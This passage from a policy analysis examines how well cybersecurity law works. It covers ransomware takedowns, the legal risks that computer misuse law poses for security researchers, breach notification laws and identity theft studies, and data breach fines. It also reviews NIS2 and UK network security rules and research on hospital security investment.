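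Rivals quickly filled the gap. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, reported that a new gang called RansomHub began listing victims within a week of the LockBit takedown, and that another gang, Qilin, almost doubled the number of victims it listed that month. LockBit also recovered, and by early 2026 it was one of four gangs that together claimed 41% of all listed victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*.

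Data on ransom payments are more encouraging. American financial firms report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts reported ransoms at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, a fall of a third. Police had disrupted the gang ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. But the number of incidents barely changed, from 1,512 to 1,476. The figures also vary a lot from year to year, with incidents falling by 14% in 2022 and rising by 25% in 2023, so one good year is weak evidence that the takedowns caused the fall in payments.

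Ransomware payments have at least stayed at their lower level. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. That drop will probably disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Its 2024 total started at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis credits police action, which broke up large gangs into smaller and less competent ones, as well as better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators not to pay. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, but together they seem to have made each attack less profitable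 without making attacks rarer.

### The cost to security research

Computer misuse law also applies to people who look for flaws to get them fixed. A researcher who suspects that a baby monitor streams video to anyone with the right web address can test her own monitor safely enough. If the flaw is on the company's server, she may have to open a stranger's stream to confirm it, as an attacker would. The US act forbids access "without authorization" and allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by companies. The British act passed in 1990 without a defence for research in the public interest.

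The case of Andrew Auernheimer shows why researchers worry. In 2010 he and a partner collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's website by changing a number in a web address, and passed them to a journalist. A judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Honest researchers use the same technique, though Auernheimer's own motives were doubtful.

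The threat of prosecution deters security researchers far more than criminals. A gang member in a country that won't extradite him is unlikely to be convicted. A researcher who reports a flaw under her own name gives the company evidence against her, so even a light penalty may deter her. It is hard to measure how much research the law prevents, because research that never happens leaves no record. Fear of prosecution can also undermine other kinds of rules. Britain's requirement that manufacturers publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities achieves little if the people who find them are afraid to report them.

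In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. The ruling reduces the legal risk for researchers who break a website's terms of use, but not for those who get around a password. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and done mainly to make products or their users safer. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

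Belgium went further in 2023 and wrote protection for researchers into law. To qualify, they must have no intent to cause harm, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, report it promptly and get official permission before publishing. The last condition has a drawback, because the threat of publication often persuades slow companies to act. Many companies also publish policies that permit testing, which makes the access authorised, but only on their own systems.

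### How much a takedown prevents

The effects of the booter takedowns look smaller when spread over a year. If attacks would otherwise have been even, a fall of 32% for ten weeks prevents 0.32 × 10/52, or about 6%, of the year's attacks. On the same assumption, the December 2022 seizures, which cut attacks by 20–40% for six weeks, prevented between 2% and 5%, or less if part of the fall was the usual Christmas dip. Police could repeat the operation every few months, but the failure of the second wave suggests that each repeat would achieve less as the less committed operators leave and the rest learn to recover.

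The effect on a single ransomware gang can last longer, perhaps a year or more in LockBit's case, although arrests seem to have mattered more there than the seizure of its servers. The effect on the total number of attacks is much harder to detect. Punishment is still worthwhile, since even a few weeks of fewer attacks spare some victims, and the British adverts suggest that publicising a law can cheaply add to its effect. But police have to keep mounting operations to maintain that benefit, because each one leaves the same flaws for the next attacker to use.

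## Making organisations report breaches and fining them afterwards

Breach notification laws put pressure on the organisations that attackers break into, which police operations do not. Legislators expected these laws to reduce harm in three ways. Suppose the baby monitor's maker loses a file containing the names and bank details of 100,000 customers. The company writes to the customers, who can then ask the credit bureaus to freeze their records to stop others opening accounts in their names. News of the breach embarrasses the company into spending more on security, and its competitors may do the same to avoid similar headlines. In some states the company must also tell the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue.

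Each of these would affect the data differently. Warnings can prevent identity theft but not the breach itself, so if only warnings worked, identity theft would fall while breaches continued at the same rate. Embarrassment should make breaches rarer. Action by regulators could reduce both, but mainly in states where companies have to report breaches to them.

### Did identity theft fall?

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) found that the laws had no significant effect. An article with the same title (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reported that they reduced identity theft by 6.1%. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues, which put the reduction at 5.7%, shows most of what had changed. Both drafts apply difference-in-differences to victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

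| | 2008 draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2002–2006 | 2002–2009 |
| States with a law by the end | 28 | 45 |
| Half-yearly observations | 510 | 800 |
| Main measure | Reports per 100,000 people | Logarithm of the number of reports |
| Estimated change | −0.1% | −5.7% |
| Approximate 95% range | −4% to +4% | −10% to −2% |

The extra years of data seem to have mattered most. By 2009, 17 more states had a law and the early adopters had lived with theirs for longer. The later draft still found a fall of about 4% using the old measure, reports per 100,000 people, though it was only marginally significant. Switching to the logarithm, which measures change in percentage terms, raised the estimate to 5.7% and made it more precise, although the same switch had made little difference in 2008. The later draft also made smaller changes, dropping a few economic controls and counting laws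 that took effect late in a half-year from the next one. The 2008 result therefore probably meant that it was too early to tell, not that the laws had no effect.

The later estimate has weaknesses too. It gives every state the same weight, although in 2009 the FTC received more than 42,000 reports from California and 192 from North Dakota, so the national total may not have fallen by 5.7%. The draft also found no further benefit from stricter laws, and when it split the results by time, it found a clear effect only about a year after adoption.

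Surveys suggested that identity theft had 8.9 million victims in 2005, but the FTC received only about 248,000 complaints, or one for every 36 victims. If notification letters raised the share of victims who complain from 2.8% to 3%, complaints would rise by 7% even if the number of thefts stayed the same, which would hide some of the laws' benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this effect by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held.

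Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, extended the period to 2017 and found a smaller fall of 2.5%, give or take 3 points, so the true effect could be zero. They suggest that later laws added little because large companies had already adopted the practices that the early laws required. By 2008, 84% of American firms were in states with a law.

Which of these figures is most believable depends partly on how much identity theft comes from breaches. Romanosky and colleagues describe their result as a fall in the identity theft that breaches cause, but the reports they counted include thefts with other causes, such as stolen wallets. Surveys put the share of identity theft that comes from businesses between 11% and 35%. To cut the total by 6.1%, the laws would have had to prevent about one in six of the thefts that come from businesses if the share is 35%, and more than half if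 it is 11%.

That is hard to reconcile with how people respond to warnings. After the data broker ChoicePoint exposed the records of 163,000 people, fewer than 10% accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. Kesari estimates that 9% to 30% of people take up protection services, and suggests enrolling people automatically and letting them opt out.

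If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, 30% of the people warned take precautions, and the precautions always work, identity theft falls by 0.35 × 0.30, or 10.5%. If breaches cause 11% and 10% of people act, it falls by 1.1%. People can also protect themselves without signing up for anything, for example by cancelling a card, but precautions sometimes fail. Warnings alone could plausibly explain a fall of a few per cent, which fits Bisogni and Asghari's estimate better than the higher ones. The laws may also reduce the loss from each theft, because people who know about a breach can spot fraud sooner, but counting thefts would not measure that.

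### Telling the regulator

Notification laws differ in whom companies must tell, how quickly and about what. Kesari used these differences to estimate the effect of each provision separately, comparing the states that adopted it with a synthetic control built from FTC data for 2000 to 2020.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
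| Duty to tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell the credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling people | −9.3% |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data if the thief also got the key | −11.5% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Attorneys general have powers that customers lack. They can seek court orders, compensation and penalties, and they can combine their cases. But the table doesn't show that enforcement caused the fall in identity theft. Notifying credit bureaus had nearly as large an effect, although they can't issue fines and can only help people block new accounts. Kesari concluded that it helps to notify organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer, but acknowledged that his method can't identify what they do with the information. Bisogni and Asghari found that identity theft did not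 clearly fall any further where attorneys general published the notices, which is evidence against embarrassment as the explanation.

The encryption result suggests another way these laws may work. Most states exempt encrypted data from notification because a thief can't read it, but some still require a report if the thief also stole the key. In those states, the exemption rewards a company for encrypting its files and keeping the key safe, which is a much more specific incentive than avoiding embarrassment. Kesari thinks this specificity may be important, and that states could tie other exemptions to particular security measures.

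Taken individually, these figures are probably too high. The six reductions add up to 47%, more than the entire share of identity theft that surveys trace to businesses. States often revise several provisions of a law over time, and Kesari's estimate for each one doesn't control for the others. If a state introduced a deadline and a duty to tell the regulator in the same year, the estimate for each would include the effect of both. Spillovers between states, however, bias the estimated reductions downward.

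Most states let a company stay silent about a breach if it investigates and finds that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Although companies could abuse this exemption, reported identity theft was 4.9% higher in states without it (4% in Kesari's 2022 draft). Kesari doubts that unnecessary notification letters cause theft. He thinks it more likely that having to investigate improves a company's security, or that companies invest in security in advance for the chance to avoid a damaging announcement. People who receive too many letters might also stop reading them.

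An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used ordinary regression on data up to 2015, found instead that the low-risk exemption was associated with more identity theft, as were deadlines and rules on encrypted data. Both studies found that telling regulators and credit bureaus helps, as does a right to sue. The benefit of telling the regulator is therefore the more reliable finding, even if 9.6% is too high, while the result for low-risk breaches is too uncertain to base a law on.

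### Did breaches become rarer?

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches, and that misuse of the data did not fall in the longer term. They describe these results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning that the estimated effects were close to zero with a narrow margin of error. The results held across different kinds of firm, breach and law. By contrast, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that firms suffered significantly fewer breaches once the laws were in force. Both studies used difference-in-differences and relied on states adopting their laws at different times.

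The studies may disagree partly because they covered different organisations. Kim and colleagues followed individual firms and checked whether they appointed executives with IT expertise and fixed weaknesses in their internal controls, which suggests that the firms were fairly large and probably listed on the stock market. The effect was strongest at firms that relied on sensitive customer data or owned more digital assets. Such firms account for only some breaches. Of 773 American breaches from 2002 to 2007 that Romanosky and colleagues tabulated in their 2008 draft, businesses suffered 246, schools and universities another 246, government bodies 201 and medical organisations 80. If a law cut breaches at businesses by a quarter and did nothing elsewhere, the total would fall by only 8%. The choice of sample can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Greenwood and Vaaler also looked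 at different kinds of firm.

Another part may come from what they counted, because notification laws bring more breaches to light. Bisogni and Asghari estimated that recorded breaches rose by 11% after a state adopted a law, give or take 12 points, and by 28% where the attorney general published the notices. An 11% rise in the share of breaches that comes to light would cancel out a 10% fall in actual breaches, so a study could precisely estimate no change even though breaches had fallen. This would distort the results of Kim and colleagues less if breaches at large companies tended to become public anyway.

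The fall they found could also have happened because companies looked less hard for breaches. A company that would rather not write to its customers has a reason to do this, since it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The new IT executives and repaired controls count against this explanation, because a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have little reason to pay for either.

The method itself can also mislead when places adopt a law at different times, because it uses early adopters as the comparison for late ones. Suppose Ohio's law is still reducing its breaches by a further 10 each year when Alaska adopts one, and Alaska's law also reduces breaches by 10 in its first year. Comparing Alaska with Ohio gives an effect of zero, although both laws worked. Kesari gives this kind of bias as a reason to prefer synthetic controls.

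It is also hard to say when a law began to apply to a given firm, because coverage depends on where the customers live, not where the company is based. ChoicePoint, based near Atlanta, had to notify Californians under California's law. A national retailer based in a state that adopted its law late had therefore been subject to other states' laws for years. If its breaches fell when its home state passed its law, something else must explain the timing, such as closer attention from the local attorney general.

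The evidence suggests that some large companies with a lot of customer data improved their security, but it doesn't show that breaches became rarer overall.

### What embarrassment costs

If companies improved, fear of losing customers was probably not the main reason. Hydari and colleagues used debit card payments through one bank at 302 stores over 20 weeks and found no loss of sales at Home Depot after its 2014 breach. The margin of error for sales would allow for a fall of up to about 16%, but the estimate for the number of visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. Customers who had switched to cash would look like lost customers in this data, which makes the lack of a visible fall more convincing.

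Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected to lose customers. Its statement to investors after the breach listed the costs of liability, lawsuits and repairs, but not lost sales. Criminals had used a version of the same malicious software against Target in 2013, and the publicity did not lead Home Depot to protect itself in time. This is one company in one market, and customers may find it easier to leave a website than the only hardware store in town.

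Investors don't punish companies for long either. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which the share prices of breached companies fell 0.6% on the day of the announcement and soon recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach that exposed more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

A notification law can still make breaches expensive when customers and investors don't react. The company has to send letters, set up a call centre and often pay for credit monitoring. If this costs $5 per person, the baby monitor's maker has to spend $500,000 on its lost file even if every customer stays. The law then works more like a tax on lost records than a public shaming, which could explain how firms might improve their security even though their sales don't suffer.

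### Fines and lawsuits

Laws can penalise a company after a breach for poor security or for failing to report the breach. American notification laws mostly penalise the failure to report, often with small fines. When Romanosky and colleagues reviewed these laws, Arizona and Arkansas capped the penalty at $10,000, Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000 and Florida at $500,000, while many states set no maximum.

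The FTC has been largely responsible for punishing poor security. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it needs a more specific law to do so, and in ChoicePoint's case it used the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The company paid a $10 million fine, $5 million into a fund for victims, $10 million to settle a class action, and $1 million for states' legal costs and an education campaign.

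These sums bear little relation to the number of people affected. ChoicePoint's $26 million came to about $160 for each person whose records it exposed, while TJX's total costs came to less than $4 per record. The amounts depend heavily on negotiation. Attorneys general from across the country jointly settled with Uber for $148 million over a breach that the company had kept secret for about a year. California has since adopted a formula that lets victims claim at least $100 per record without proving a loss. If a breach exposed the records of a million Californians and all of them won their claims, the company would owe at least $100 million.

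The GDPR instead ties the maximum fine to the size of the company. For failures of security or notification, regulators can generally fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They set the amount within that limit by weighing factors such as how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, whether the organisation was negligent and how well it cooperated. Bisogni and Asghari write that American administrative penalties are two orders of magnitude smaller than European ones, and that European regulators don't have to show that anyone lost money.

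Large fines can discourage companies from reporting breaches, because the report is also evidence against them. Suppose a company that reports a breach can expect a fine of €1 million for poor security. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying €3 million. The expected cost of silence is €600,000, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet. Raising the penalty for concealment above €5 million would make reporting cheaper. Regulators can also reduce the fine for companies that come forward, but this weakens the punishment for poor security.

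European companies nevertheless report a great deal. The Dutch regulator received 20,881 notifications in 2018, while an American non-profit recorded 1,244 breaches in the whole of the United States. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the European definition covers any accidental disclosure of personal data, such as an email to the wrong person, while the American figure includes only breaches that became public. Bisogni and Asghari also think that European companies report freely because national authorities don't publish the notices. European regulators therefore get plenty of information, but companies avoid most of the embarrassment. If Kesari is right that telling regulators does more good than shaming companies, the European approach is better.

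Lawsuits work less well as a deterrent. American courts usually dismiss claims from people who are worried about their stolen data but haven't lost money. Companies settle 30% more often when the victims allege a financial loss, according to research that Kesari cites, and those that offer free credit monitoring face fewer suits. Whether a company pays depends more on what the thieves did with the data than on how carelessly the company stored it. This may be why a right to sue had the smallest effect in Kesari's results, and why that effect shrank over time.

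None of these studies compares fined companies with similar companies that escaped a fine, so there is no good estimate of whether fines lead to fewer breaches at the fined companies or their competitors. The nearest evidence comes from studies of pollution. Romanosky and colleagues cite research on American oil shipments which found that a 10% increase in coast guard monitoring cut the volume spilled by 3.1% and raised the number of recorded spills by 2.1%, presumably because inspectors caught more of them. They also cite a study of factories that had to publish their toxic emissions, which found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most. Both findings suggest that companies respond to scrutiny. But inspectors can watch a ship unload and measure what a factory emits, whereas a data regulator usually learns about a company's security only after a breach.

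A rare penalty also has to be very large to change a company's behaviour. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and could eliminate the risk by spending $2 million a year on security. A breach that costs it $26 million, as ChoicePoint's did, has an expected cost of $1.3 million a year, so the company saves money by doing nothing. The spending pays for itself only if a breach costs more than $40 million.

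## Requiring organisations to manage their own cyber risk

A risk-management duty lets a regulator act before a breach happens. The company in the last example gained an average of $700,000 a year by neglecting security. If a regulator inspects one company in ten each year and fines those with poor security more than $7 million, the expected fine exceeds that gain. But this works only if inspectors can tell good security from a well-written description of it, and most of the argument over this kind of rule is about whether they can.

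### Why the law leaves the choice to the organisation

A hospital may have a body scanner that runs on an operating system its maker stopped updating years ago. The hospital can't patch the scanner, but it can disconnect it from the internet. An online shop can patch its servers overnight but can't take them offline. The hospital couldn't comply with a law that made everyone install patches within a week, and a law that required isolation would close the shop. A risk-management duty instead requires both to work out what could go wrong and take proportionate measures.

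The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, a guide to its proposed cybersecurity law, gives a similar reason for having twelve regulators instead of one. Energy companies depend heavily on turbines, substations and gas pipes, while cloud companies run mostly on ordinary IT, so they face different threats.

Security measures can also do harm. *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) found that after a breach, American hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give patients with chest pain an electrocardiogram. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security procedures slowed staff down, though a breach may disrupt a hospital in other ways. A hospital is better placed than a legislator to notice when a security measure, such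 as a new login screen, delays treatment.

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argued that it suits industries whose members differ a lot and whose results a regulator can't easily measure. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as seat belts, when the members are alike, or set a limit, as it does for factory emissions, when it can measure results. Cybersecurity regulators can rarely do either. The difficulty of measuring results also makes it hard for a regulator to find out whether its rule is working.

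The standard objection is that the duty produces paperwork rather than security. The hospital hires a consultant, who writes a risk register that lists the scanner as "high risk, under review". The inspector accepts the register, and nobody isolates the scanner. A harsher version is that the duty makes security worse, because the engineer who would have isolated the scanner spends the month filling in the register.

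Requiring organisations to plan has worked in at least one other field. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic waste. Factories in those states cut toxic releases more than factories elsewhere in the country, and the effect was measurable for up to six years. But planning can also save a factory money by showing that it is wasting expensive chemicals. A hospital that isolates its scanner may prevent an attack, but it doesn't get that kind of saving.

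### What NIS2 requires

The EU's 2016 directive left each country to decide which operators were essential enough to cover, and their choices varied widely. NIS2 sets the criteria itself and covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, water, food and public administration. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and total assets above €10 million. Some organisations, such as the companies that run the internet's address system, are covered at any size.

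The directive requires organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures in ten areas. Most of these are processes, such as analysing risks, handling incidents, keeping backups, training staff and testing whether the measures work. A few come closer to prescribing a technology, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), which the directive requires only "where appropriate". In October 2024, the European Commission added much more detailed requirements for cloud companies and some other digital providers.

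Organisations must also consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers and the quality of the suppliers' products. The hospital therefore has a legal reason to ask the scanner's maker how long it will provide updates. If only a few companies make such scanners, the hospital has little power to negotiate a longer period.

Under NIS2, an organisation's management body must approve and oversee its security measures and take training, and its members can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. A director who might be personally liable is more likely to support the security team's requests for money. She also has a strong motive to keep records showing that she did everything the law required, as the paperwork objection predicts.

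Reporting has three main deadlines. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant because of the disruption it could cause, even if it has caused none yet.

The directive divides organisations into essential and important ones, and treats the first group more strictly.

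| | Essential | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Large hospital, large electricity company | Medium-sized hospital, food manufacturer |
| Supervision | Regulators can inspect at any time | Regulators act on signs of a violation |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher |
| Temporary ban on top managers | Possible as a last resort | No |

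For a hospital group with a turnover of €200 million, 2% is only €4 million, so the ceiling is €10 million. For an electricity company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €400 million. Countries must allow fines up to these amounts, but regulators can impose much smaller ones.

### Late national laws

An EU directive instructs governments, so organisations have to comply only once their own country has passed a law. Governments had until 17 October 2024 to pass one, but only six of the 27 had done so by January 2025, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Eight still lacked the rules later that year, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025).

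| Date | Countries without a complete NIS2 law |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21 |
| May 2025 | 19 |
| August 2025 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 4 |

In July 2026 the Commission took the last four, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and continuing penalties, as The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026) reported. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported the amount for Ireland. Governments rarely pay such fines because they usually pass the law while the case is under way, and the Commission then drops the case.

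The threat, or the embarrassment, seems to have had some effect. The Dutch law was due to take effect on 15 August for around 8,000 organisations, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. In France, the National Assembly passed its bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November, but still had to agree a common text with the Senate. The bill would raise the number of organisations with these duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The target for them to adapt is the end of 2028, according to Musset's *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (2026). Ireland's cabinet had only just approved the publication of a bill by 2 December, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026). Spain had given no date when the Commission went to court.

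On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to make the NIS2 directive clearer (Cork Safety Alerts, *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*) and compliance easier. Officials have said that the unclear rules contributed to the delays.

Because NIS2 took effect in some countries two years or more before others, researchers could compare the change in the number of ransomware victims in the early countries with the change in the late ones. They could count the victims that gangs list on their leak pages instead of relying on official reports. The comparison would be rough, because governments that were slow to pass the law may also be slow at other things that matter for security, and a company that operates in both groups of countries may have improved its systems everywhere at once.

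### Britain's review of its own rules

Britain has a longer record because it put the 2016 directive into law in May 2018 and kept the rules after leaving the EU. They cover energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure, along with cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines. The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, published in 2022, concluded that the rules were largely working and should stay.

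The evidence behind that judgement is thin. The government invited every organisation covered by the rules to answer a survey, and 82 did, a response rate of 14%. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), a watchdog that checks the evidence for British regulation, noted in its assessment of the review, *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), that the previous review had a response rate of 23%.

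Among the operators of essential services that replied, 28% had introduced policies or processes since the rules began, 51% had updated them and 71% said their boards had become more supportive of cybersecurity. But only 16% of operators replied, so the share of all operators with more supportive boards could be anywhere from 11% to 95%, depending on the operators that didn't reply. Organisations that take security seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 71%.

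The improvement plans are better evidence. Sixty-one operators, 14% of the total, confirmed that they had put plans in place to reduce their vulnerabilities. The government concluded that these organisations would have had more vulnerabilities without the rules. A plan is still a document, but it commits an operator to fixing something, and a regulator can check whether it did.

The regulators thought the rules had probably sped up improvements rather than led to new ones. Organisations were already changing their systems because of the GDPR, or because they feared losing money or their reputation. If a water company would have secured its remote controls in 2022 anyway and the rules made it do so in 2020, the rules added only two years of better protection.

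The incident reports were close to useless as a measure of security. The government had expected 1,348 a year but received 13 in 2019 and 12 in 2020. The rules required a report only when an incident had significantly disrupted a service, so a hospital would not have had to report a gang that had broken into its network but not yet locked its files. Some organisations also seemed reluctant to report for fear of a fine, although reporting is not in itself a reason for one. With so few reports, the total could easily change by three or four between years by chance, so even a real improvement of a quarter could not be told apart from chance.

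The review found that regulators weren't using their enforcement powers even when cases merited it, and said the responsible department should find out why. Regulators also said they needed more resources. Weak enforcement undermines the duty's main advantage over a fine after a breach, because companies that expect no penalty from an inspection need not factor inspections into their decisions.

The government raised its estimate of what the rules cost business from £20.4 million to £49.2 million a year, or more than £80,000 for each of the roughly 590 organisations covered. It admitted that it could not assess the rules' effect on the number of incidents without a counterfactual. The RPC accepted the evidence as proportionate but asked for better incident reporting and suggested a more rigorous evaluation for the next review, due in 2027.

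### The bill to replace them

Only 9% of the operators that replied said they had the resources to manage risks from their suppliers. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests and other pathology services for the National Health Service. The attack led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and it contributed to a patient's death. The rules covered the hospitals, but regulators had no power to extend them to a supplier just because hospitals depended on it.

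The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give them that power. It would also cover data centres, large companies that manage electricity demand from smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report incidents that could have a significant impact as well as those that already have, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Regulators could recover their full costs from the organisations they supervise. The bill would also bring the maximum fines closer to those for breaking data protection law or the rules on products such as baby monitors. The government estimates the cost at less than £150 million a year.

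The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill had reached the House of Lords by June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's page for the bill. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reported that peers have debated whether to make executives personally liable. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on learning from cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even after the bill becomes law, most of the new duties will have to wait for further regulations and a period of adjustment.

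One of the government's arguments for the bill is that nationally significant cyber incidents more than doubled to 204 in the year to September 2025. This increase doesn't show that the 2018 rules failed, partly because the count isn't limited to the organisations they cover.

### Spending because the law requires it

A much larger 2025 survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports part of the paperwork objection. Of the 1,080 professionals surveyed, 70% named compliance as the main driver of their organisation's security spending. Companies that sell compliance services seem to know this. For example, FW.MEDIA's *Les 15 000 entreprises qui découvriront NIS 2 après le vote* (2026), a sponsored article, warns French firms of fines of up to 2% of turnover and offers advice on structuring their compliance.

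The 70% figure is good evidence that regulation influences budgets, which both critics and supporters of these rules expect. It doesn't show how much of the money the organisations would have spent anyway. A manager who wants a new monitoring system may also find it easier to get funding by calling the system a legal requirement. In that case the law has helped her, even though she gives "compliance" as her reason in the survey.

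Only 35% reported faster or more accurate detection of incidents, though some of the others may have improved in other ways, such as by keeping better backups.

Half of the respondents found patching the hardest duty. Paperwork helps least with patching, because a policy that requires staff to install updates within 30 days leaves every flaw open until somebody installs them. Patching also depends on others more than any other duty does, since a hospital can't install an update that its scanner's maker never wrote. If organisations struggle most with closing flaws, either they need more staff and better tools or their suppliers need to ship products with fewer flaws.

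### American grid operators and state laws

Weak enforcement might explain the disappointing British results, so a regime with stronger enforcement is a useful comparison. Grid operators in the United States have had to follow cybersecurity standards since the federal energy regulator approved them in 2008. The standards are stricter than NIS2 about particular measures, and auditors check compliance. In 2019 the body that enforces them fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations.

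The fine shows that regulators can find poor practice before an attack exposes it. Neither the fine nor the incident figures show how many attacks the standards prevent. Utilities reported no cybersecurity incidents under the standards in 2015 or 2016. Yet for 2016 the US Department of Energy's reporting forms recorded four in the electricity sector, and a government response team dealt with 59 across the energy sector, which includes oil and gas. The standards required a report only if an attack had compromised or disrupted a utility's critical work. In 2018 the regulator ordered a broader definition that included attempts. Britain's reporting requirement was also too narrow, so the official counts would have made either regime look like a near-total success.

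State laws should be easier to study because states adopt them at different times, but comparing states would still miss part of the laws' effect. Since 2010, for example, Massachusetts has required anyone who holds its residents' personal data to keep a written security programme and to encrypt the data on laptops. Like notification laws, these rules apply wherever the holder is based, so they can also affect security in the states used for comparison.

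Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, instead compared types of rule. He concluded that risk-management duties like those federal law imposes on banks and hospitals, combined with state breach notification laws, worked better than either alone. This makes sense if notification laws push companies towards the few measures that spare them from having to notify people of a breach, such as encrypting laptops, while a risk-management duty makes them address their other security risks. But banks and hospitals differ from other organisations in many ways besides the rules they follow, and recorded breaches are an unreliable measure of actual ones, so his result is suggestive at best.

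### What happened in American hospitals

Hospitals provide the best test of the paperwork objection, because researchers have detailed records of their security and their breaches. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better at hospitals the researchers classed as "substantive" adopters, which made the technology part of how they operated, than at "symbolic" adopters, which bought it largely for appearances.

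This is close to what the objection predicts, but the evidence has an important weakness. The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from statistical patterns and traits such as size, age and ownership, without observing what hospitals did with their new software. A small hospital that is sincere about security might still suffer more breaches because it can't afford a security team.

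Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found a compatible result in data on 2,386 healthcare organisations. Those that invested in security before a breach later had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller when organisations invested under outside regulatory pressure. Organisations that invest only under pressure may spend the money badly, as the objection implies, or they may have started with worse security.

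*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), a later study by the same two researchers, tested what happens when hospitals formally declare that they meet a standard. To qualify for US government payments for adopting electronic health records, hospitals had to attest, among other things, that they had analysed their security risks. The study matched attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Breaches by outsiders fell at the attesting hospitals in the short term, but did not keep falling the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no detectable effect on deliberate breaches by insiders.

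The early fall in outside breaches is evidence against the claim that declarations don't change what organisations do. But the effect faded quickly, which suggests that hospitals made an effort to qualify for the payment and then relaxed. The early rise in accidental breaches could mean that staff were making mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or that hospitals had started noticing mistakes they used to miss. Hospitals also chose whether and when to attest, so the better-run ones may have gone first, and matching can only partly correct for this.

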